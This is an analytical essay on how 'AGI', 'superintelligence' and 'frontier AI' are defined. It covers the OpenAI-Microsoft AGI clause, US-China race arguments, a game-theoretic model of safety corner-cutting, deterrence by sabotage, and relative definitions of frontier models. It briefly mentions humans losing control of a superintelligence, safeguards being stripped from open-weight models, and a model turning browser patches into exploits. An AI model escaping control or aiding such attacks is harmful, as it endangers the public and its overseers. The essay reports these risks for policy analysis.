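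"Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and AI might reach each of those thresholds in a different year. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake in which meaning was used.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a sum of money in an undisclosed agreement, according to a report by The Information cited in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive under its cap on shareholder returns, about $100 billion. Microsoft, one of those investors, was by 2023 aiming for a return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

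The profit test changed whom the clause protected. OpenAI had wanted the clause to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but under the new terms nothing would legally count as AGI until the technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. Profit is also a poor proxy for general ability, since a system that sold advertising extremely well might pass the test while failing at most other work. Applying the test would also have required judgment, because somebody would have had to forecast how much OpenAI's systems were able to earn.

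By 2025 the AGI clause was a bargaining tool. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes a finding of AGI by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran to 2030. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (Landymore, *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*).

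On 28 October 2025, OpenAI lost the final decision on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but did not give the panel a definition to apply or name its members. The new terms also made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. A positive verdict would still have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would lapse in 2030 in any case. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, the contract would apply compute thresholds, which count operations, to the models.

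The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause, which OpenAI never invoked, is no longer in force, and The Decoder reports the same.

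Over seven years, two companies with excellent lawyers tried a comparison with human workers, a profit figure and a panel of judges, then replaced them all with calendar dates. Dates were enough because the companies only had to divide money and rights, but a regulator worried about what a system can do cannot use a date in place of a test of its capabilities.

### Why companies changed words

The companies say they switched from the term AGI to superintelligence because AI improved. Wu pointed to progress from high-school to doctoral level within three years and to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suleyman cited models that reason step by step, and Zuckerberg cited signs of self-improvement. AI had in fact improved, with GPT-5 scoring more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

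But GPT-5 was still well short of AGI on that scale, and none of these executives named a test of AGI that a system had passed. Wu said in September 2025 that AGI "now appears inevitable". Six weeks later, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported him as saying that it was already a reality. The technology seems unlikely to have changed that much in six weeks. Progress towards AGI also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI began to write about superintelligence in 2023, when its best model was still GPT-4. A better explanation is in Sutskever and Leike's footnote, which says they wanted to work on a harder safety problem.

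A rival explanation is that "AGI" was no longer commercially useful. The best evidence is Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI had barred it from building AGI on its own. Nine days after OpenAI lifted that restriction, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Goldman and Kahn (2025) describe this sequence in their headline, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The contract explains the timing but not the choice of word, because Microsoft was by then also free to say "AGI". Meta and Alibaba had no such contract with OpenAI.

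Research on technological expectations suggests a motive that could apply to all of these companies. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) argues that promises about a technology help to bring it about, because they attract investment and give scattered people a common direction. Such a promise presumably becomes riskier as it comes due, because investors can then compare it with what the company delivered. By 2025 people were testing claims about AGI against real products, but nobody could yet test claims about superintelligence that way. A company could also ask for a larger investment by promising superintelligence.

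This explanation fits the missing definitions and the vague dates, but it fits OpenAI's recent documents less well. On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, Altman published a new set of principles. Index.vn counted 12 mentions of AGI in the earlier Charter. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) finds only two in the new document, which talks about AI in general and omits the promise to stop competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a turn from the future towards present-day politics. If OpenAI wanted only a bigger promise, one would expect superintelligence to replace AGI in the new principles. OpenAI also still gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Since September 2026, some executives have also adopted "SI", the government's new name for all AI, which makes company usage even harder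 to interpret.

On balance, better AI systems probably made the bigger promise of superintelligence believable, while the need to hire staff, raise capital and get out of old contracts influenced when each company made it.

### The marketing criticism

Critics go further and treat the whole vocabulary as marketing. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, the journalist Brian Merchant uses OpenAI as his main example. He presents its story of building an AI for the good of humanity as a distilled form of Silicon Valley mythology, and as a product of the years when interest rates were near zero and investors were looking for the next giant start-up. On this view, warnings that a product may overpower humanity can also serve as marketing, because they imply that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

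The companies can answer that Good and Bostrom worried about such machines long before anyone had one to sell. Warning of extinction is also an unlikely way to attract customers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked for inspections of their own future work, and Suleyman publicly admits that he doesn't know how to make a self-improving system safe.

A company can both believe a warning and profit from it, so a more useful test of its belief is what it gave up because of the warning. By that test, the evidence that OpenAI believes its own warnings is weak. It asked for rules that would have exempted the products it was then selling, and it closed its Superalignment team less than a year into a four-year programme. Microsoft has said that it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, which would be a real sacrifice if a less cautious competitor pulled ahead. A self-interested warning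 can still be correct, so this evidence does not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

AI companies use the word "superintelligence" inconsistently, which limits what legislators can do with company statements. A law that applied to any firm that says it aims to build superintelligence would cover Microsoft because of its diagnostic system, but could miss Anthropic, which uses the term "powerful AI". Any firm the law did cover could avoid it by changing its public description of its aims.

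## Superintelligence in arguments about a race

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if one country slows its developers down, another will build superintelligence first. This is race framing, which presents AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. Opponents also use it against laws on existing models. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid in 2024 for a website with the warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

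Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is a line that a developer can cross.
2. Whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. A rival is trying to cross it.
4. A country that restrains its own developers will therefore lose.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* divides the case for racing in a similar way, and argues that people usually debate whether there is a race and take the other parts for granted. Intelligence agencies can investigate what a rival is trying to build. But whether there is a finish line and what anyone would gain by crossing it depend on what "superintelligence" means.

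### From Bostrom to a Manhattan Project

The idea of a lasting advantage comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends largely on how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If the transition took days, the leading project would probably complete it before its nearest rival had begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

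Superintelligence means outperforming humans, which does not by itself give a country a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals. If two countries had equally good superintelligences, both machines would meet Bostrom's definition, but neither country would dominate the other. A machine well short of superintelligence might also give a country a decisive advantage if it excelled at the right military task. The race argument therefore also depends on the claim that a rival's AI will still be far behind when the first superintelligence appears.

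Politicians were already calling AI a race by 2018. The year before, Vladimir Putin had said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark cited in *Killer Apps* (2019), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. China had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. But they warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

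Putin and the Chinese planners were talking about leadership in AI generally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a race to AGI in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Transformer summarises it, he called AI a decisive strategic technology, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. His warning suggests he did not think the Chinese leadership had yet joined the race. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, so he would profit if governments and companies took his advice.

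Leaders of AI companies have made similar arguments. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The Commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of this description fits AGI as most people use the term, but the second is much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and Morris and colleagues would classify such a system as superintelligence. The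 description therefore leaves unclear whether the programme should stop once its systems match people or continue until they surpass everyone at everything. The original Manhattan Project had the clearer goal of building a working bomb.

### The argument against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept most of the race argument but reject its conclusion. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense and argues that it could give one state a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. For example, AI might reveal the location of every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make a missile defence that nothing could get through. The paper contrasts this with "subnuclear dominance", in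 which a state could subdue its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that superintelligence will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation. Its example starts with one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A developer makes 10,000 copies and runs them day and night. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The first state to do this might stay ahead for years, or indefinitely.

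Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would not wait for the United States to finish building superintelligence. Satellites could easily detect a giant American research site, and an enemy could attack it. Many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They instead predict a stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to missile strikes on data centres. Earlier that year, just after President Trump's inauguration, Wang, a co-author, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper does favour competition in chips and military adoption, so by "win" he may have meant something less than a monopoly on superintelligence.

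Sabotage as a deterrent also depends on a definition. Each government must decide which projects count as a bid for superintelligence, and its rivals must know roughly where that threshold is. A government that sets the threshold too low may bomb a harmless project and start a war, while one that sets it too high may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list the definition of escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about how dangerous the same project was.

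Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the theory with a narrower definition of superintelligence as a system that exceeds human ability "across all strategically important domains". This definition fits the purpose better, but governments would still have to agree on which domains are strategically important, and a government that wants to build such a system has a reason to keep the list long. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of the original paper by repeating its main claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

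### A model of the race

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already shown with a simple mathematical model how competition could lead careful people to take such a risk.

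In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

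A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much capability matters. When µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and a team can easily overtake the others by skimping on safety.

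Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, there are two teams, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. This is plausible because a laboratory may know its staff and budget well without knowing how hard the problem is.

Suppose both teams start with safety at 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, because it would have an 80 per cent chance of success and gets nothing from its rival's success. The cut therefore gains the team 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team cuts its safety,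 and its rival has the same reason to do so.

The teams stop cutting safety when it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both took every precaution, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, equilibrium safety is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster rises when teams know how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team compensates by taking more risk. In the two-team case, each sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The lead averages one-third, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

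The table gives the risk of disaster for several cases, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

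Extra teams usually increase the danger, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by cutting its precautions. This does not hold when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because with more teams the winner is then more likely to be a very capable one that had no need to cut its precautions.

The table doesn't support a general rule against governments requiring developers to publish what their models can do. Developers already know something about their own models, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing everyone's capability leaves the risk unchanged in the first two rows, lowers it when enmity is halved, and raises it when skill matters more.

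The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real laboratories. The model also assumes much of the race argument, namely that there is one finish line, that only crossing it first counts, and that the teams make no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing the last assumption by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The measure of enmity, e, helps show how race framing can affect risk. A government that tells its developers that a Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe is asking them to behave as if e were 1. If the winner's advantage would last only a few months, a rival's success would do much less harm, and a lower e would be reasonable. In the two-team case, halving e reduces the risk of disaster whatever the teams know.

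### Without a single line

CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses, and predicts many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China. No country won a race for electricity by reaching a threshold first. If AI improves gradually, a country that is ahead has better software, faster research and perhaps better weapons, but there is no point at which every other country has lost.

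Suppose a country leads by six months and pauses development for four months to test its models. If progress is gradual, its lead shrinks to two months and it gives up some income and military advantage, which it may be able to recover. Even if crossing some threshold first brings a permanent advantage, the country still crosses first. It loses only if it pauses for longer than its lead. The claim that restraint means losing therefore depends on showing that the lead is very small or that nobody knows how large it is. The second is quite plausible, since governments can hide their best systems.

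An intelligence recursion would make a short lead matter more. If it sped up AI research tenfold, a country with a six-month lead would make five years' progress before its rival began the same process. But the rival would then speed up too, and reach each stage six months after the leader. To make the advantage permanent, the leading country's government would have to use its AI during those six months to stop the rival, by sabotage, force or threats.

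There are also reasons to doubt that a lead would translate into power so quickly. Rendall and colleagues report sceptics' view that even brilliant inventions must still go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other writers expect spies to steal any breakthrough. If rivals can copy or steal a new capability within months, the argument for reaching superintelligence first becomes an argument for keeping secrets and putting new technology to use quickly. That argument gives countries good reason to compete, but it doesn't show that running a safety test would be disastrous for a country's future.

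The Biden and Trump administrations both spoke of a race with China, but they understood "winning" differently, which gave them reasons for nearly opposite policies on chips. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden feared that the first country to reach AGI would seize lasting dominance, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China can help the United States win, because it leads Chinese companies to use American technology.

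A country might also build superintelligence first and still lose. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival may overtake, the competition may lead to war, and humans may lose control of the AI. A superintelligence that nobody controls gives its builder no advantage. The more a definition of superintelligence emphasises how far the machine surpasses people, the harder it is to assume that its builders could direct it against a rival.

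### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces his main claim, that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argues that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of this story is Western, and that many of them stand to benefit from investment or looser regulation. He also argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

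Chinese policy documents give his view considerable support. According to an article in Transformer, which draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and so is not independent of him, the AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its goals are to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI about once, in passing, and promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese phrase for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which need not mean a machine that matches a human mind.

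The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to gather computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI following the American approach would need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock market launch, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think a machine must first learn to act in the physical world.

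American claims about China's intentions have also sometimes been unreliable. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Those who think the race is real can cite statements by Chinese leaders and companies. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu say they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has named ASI as a goal. China's modest spending may reflect a chip shortage that the United States deliberately caused, and it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers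 would do with more chips.

They can also point out that official plans are a poor guide to whether a country is pursuing superintelligence. Private companies began the American pursuit, so a Chinese analyst who had read only US government strategies from 2023 could have missed it. A Chinese state project might be secret. Even if none exists, China's leaders could decide to start one within weeks of seeing an American system do something alarming. Since the harm from losing to an authoritarian state could be permanent, a cautious planner might prepare for a race even if it is only fairly likely. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

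This is a good case for watching China closely and protecting American technology. It is a weaker case for avoiding all restraint, because an American sprint might persuade Chinese leaders to start the project that the planner feared. In the same Politburo session, Xi also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", which suggests some room for agreement. The public evidence shows strong competition in AI between the two countries, and Chinese companies that would like to build AGI, but not a Chinese government project to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China "does not yet appear bent" on such a race.

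### The race in 2026

President Trump announced his new name for AI in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. In the same speech, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. If Super Intelligence means all AI, as it now does in US government usage, the sentence no longer refers to a threshold that a developer could cross. A country could win in chips and lose in robots, and he did not say how to decide which result would count as winning overall.

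Trump also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, American developers have time for safety work, which weakens the claim that restraint means losing. RedState supported the claim of a lead by comparing the number of data centres, 376 in China and between 4,767 and 5,427 in the United States. The Chinese figure includes only centres that support AI, while the American figure isn't limited in that way, and neither accounts for the centres' size. Even a comparable count would be weak evidence of who was closer to superintelligence.

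Trump rejected international control of AI in the same speech. The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' as leaders jostle over dangers* reports that more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the two powers to talk to each other, as the Americans and Soviets did during the Cold War.

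They agreed to do so within days. After Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The two names cover the same subject only if "Super Intelligence" has its new American meaning. A reader who took the term to mean superintelligence would expect talks about machines that don't yet exist, but the incident channel is for problems with AI already in use.

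On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In May, Transformer had cited a report that Bessent would lead the US side in any official AI talks with China. The force may therefore include officials responsible for competing with China and for negotiating with it.

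## Frontier AI defined by the best existing models

Definitions of frontier AI often compare models with other models, unlike most definitions of superintelligence, which compare machines with humans. A comparison between models doesn't require regulators to decide what counts as human-level ability. But the best existing model changes every few weeks, so a model can count as frontier AI in August but not in October.

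### How the term entered policy

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policies that use it. *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post, traces the phrase through news and academic databases to about 2018 and finds several of the earliest uses in China. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" meant only "advanced" here, as it did in a 1955 American article that placed guided missiles at the frontier of technology.

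"Frontier AI" became a regulatory term in 2023. On 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal for regulating frontier AI. On 26 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and gave their own definition in the launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The UK government then adopted a definition for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The table quotes the three definitions and groups their wording by what it describes.

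| Definition | Kind of model | Comparison with other models | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | "highly capable foundation models" | None | "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| Frontier Model Forum, from Google | "large-scale machine-learning models" that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | None |
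| UK government, for Bletchley | "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | None |

The Forum and the UK government would classify a harmless model as frontier AI if it outperformed every rival, but Anderljung and colleagues would not. Of the three, only Anderljung and colleagues would include a mediocre general-purpose model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

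In 2023 the difference seemed unimportant, because people expected dangerous abilities to appear first in the best models. Anderljung and colleagues thought no model then in use had abilities dangerous enough to meet their definition. Since nobody could reliably predict when such abilities would emerge, they advised regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models could have them, which made being state of the art a proxy for being dangerous.

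The British government changed its definition of frontier AI within a few months. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. According to Making Science Public, the government explained the new name with a definition based on danger, which closely followed a July blog post by three members of Anderljung's group. For the summit, it switched to a definition based on comparison with other models. That comparison covered only general-purpose models, so the government had to add some specialised systems to the summit's agenda separately because they could also be dangerous.

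Both meanings are still in use. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of the field's vocabulary, notes that writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. In May 2026, Third Way described frontier models as the most advanced "at a given time" but recommended that legal definitions focus on capability.

### Exceeding and matching

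Read literally, the Forum's definition excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced existing model. Comparing a new model with those that existed just before its release makes more sense, but even that test is stricter than the founders can have intended. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led all released models from March 2023 until February 2024, so when the Forum began, neither Anthropic nor Google had released a model that exceeded the best one available. The Forum admits only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", so on a strict reading these two founders might not have qualified for membership.

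The UK's phrase "match or exceed" solves this problem but leaves the word "today's" unclear. In 2023 the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its examples. If "today" means 2023, the definition sets a fixed standard, and any model as good as those will always count as frontier AI. Dozens of models would now meet that standard. One that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. If "today" means the day someone applies the definition, only a handful of models qualify, and GPT-4 isn't one of them. The ambiguity did no harm at a two-day conference, but a statute would need to resolve it.

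Anderljung and colleagues had already quoted a looser definition of frontier models as those "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". These models must also differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. The phrase "close to" includes models just behind the leader, while the requirement of difference excludes near-copies of well-understood models, which are less likely to produce surprises.

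### How a model leaves the frontier

GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for 352 days. The 17 models that held first place after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. Some of the leads would be moderately longer under a stricter rule.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its score of 150.0 put it in first place for 61 days. The table uses scores from two editions of the index, which differ by a few tenths of a point for some models.

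| Date | Highest-scoring released model | Score | GPT-5's distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 7.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 9.4 |

GPT-5 lost first place by half a point to GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the same model. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so nobody can be confident that GPT-5 Pro was better. But under a definition that required a model to match the best score exactly, GPT-5 would have stopped being frontier AI on 7 October, even though it could still do everything it could do in August, including anything dangerous.

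A regulator could avoid such abrupt changes by allowing a margin. If frontier AI meant any model within five points of the leader, GPT-5 would have qualified until 5 February 2026, or about six months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that starts in first place will stay within *m* points of the leader for roughly *m*/14 years. A five-point margin would last a little over four months on average, and GPT-5 would have qualified for longer because progress is uneven. Choosing the margin is a policy decision, much like choosing a compute threshold.

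The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6, slightly above GPT-5. The best model at the time was six points ahead, so Kimi K2.6 was never frontier AI under either the exact test or the five-point margin. A law using either definition would have covered GPT-5 on its release but not Kimi K2.6, even though the two have about the same measured ability. If models kept their frontier status permanently, the law would continue to cover GPT-5 but still not Kimi K2.6.

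### Open-weight models behind the frontier

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own hardware. Its developer can't withdraw the copies or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards. A definition of frontier AI based on the best existing models tends to miss open-weight models, because the best of them usually trail the best closed models.

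Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models lagged behind the overall leader for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average delay was four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

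The true delay may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased, so the real frontier may be ahead of the measured one. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. About half a year seems a reasonable overall estimate.

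A model can drop out of a relative definition within half a year and still have dangerous abilities. In the same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in Epoch's cyber rankings but was months behind the leaders. A definition based strictly on comparison with the best models would probably exclude it, even though offensive cyber ability is one of the dangers Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

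The delay is also the best argument for a relative definition. New abilities usually appear first in the leading models, when only a few companies have them. A government that tests those models has some months to repair software or strengthen other defences before anyone can download an equivalent. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* similarly predicted in 2023 that a few well-resourced companies would build the most capable models and that open-source models would improve behind them. A relative definition also keeps up with progress without the legislature having to amend it. It is therefore a good way to decide which models officials should examine first, but it is badly suited to determining when a developer's safety duties end.

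Defining frontier AI by the best existing models also makes one company's duties depend on another's releases. A developer planning a model can't know what its competitors will have released by the time the model is ready. It also has a reason to keep the model just far enough behind the best one to fall outside the definition. If unreleased models count as "existing", the developer may not know which model its own will be compared with.

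Anderljung and colleagues considered a different comparison that avoids some of these problems. A regulator would find the most capable model that tests had shown to lack dangerous abilities, and apply the rules only to models likely to exceed it. An older model could then leave regulation if there was evidence that a model at least as capable was safe, but not merely because a competitor released a new one. As testers cleared increasingly capable models, the rules would cover fewer models. But it is hard to predict whether a new model will exceed the safe one, because it might use less computing power and still perform better with a better algorithm or better data.

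Defining frontier AI by danger also leaves its boundary open to change. Anderljung and colleagues call it "a dynamic category" because a model can become less dangerous as society's defences improve. But the rules then stop applying because the danger has fallen, which is a much better reason than a rival model getting a higher test score.

### Objections to the word

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Gina Helfrich, who writes on AI ethics, argued in 2024 that the word has colonial associations and draws attention towards hypothetical harms. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argues that in American history, the idea of open land ready for the taking gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". A company that describes its work as exploring a frontier may likewise suggest that nobody else has a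 claim to what it takes. The early Chinese examples show that the phrase doesn't always carry this history, but they do little to answer a complaint about how American companies use it.

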